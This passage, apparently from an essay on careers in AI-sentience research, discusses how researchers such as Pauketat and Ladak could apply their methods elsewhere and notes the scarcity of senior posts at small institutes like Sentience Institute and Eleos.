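Researchers with broader methods have more job options outside the field. Pauketat studied collective emotions in social movements at Princeton and has collaborated on research about returning captive elephants to the wild. Ladak assessed social policies at an economic consultancy and compared health programs at Charity Entrepreneurship. Both could keep earning a living by applying the same methods to subjects unrelated to AI.

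The lack of senior posts is the possible dead end with the most evidence. Pauketat was a research fellow at Sentience Institute before September 2023 and still had that title in January 2026, after leading one of its papers in 2025. Her pay and duties may have changed, and she may like the job as it is, but an institute with two or three researchers has hardly any senior posts to promote her to. Eleos has senior posts, but it has filled them with people from OpenAI, Oxford and Anthropic's fellowship. An ambitious junior researcher may have to leave for a larger organization to get the experience needed to return as a leader.
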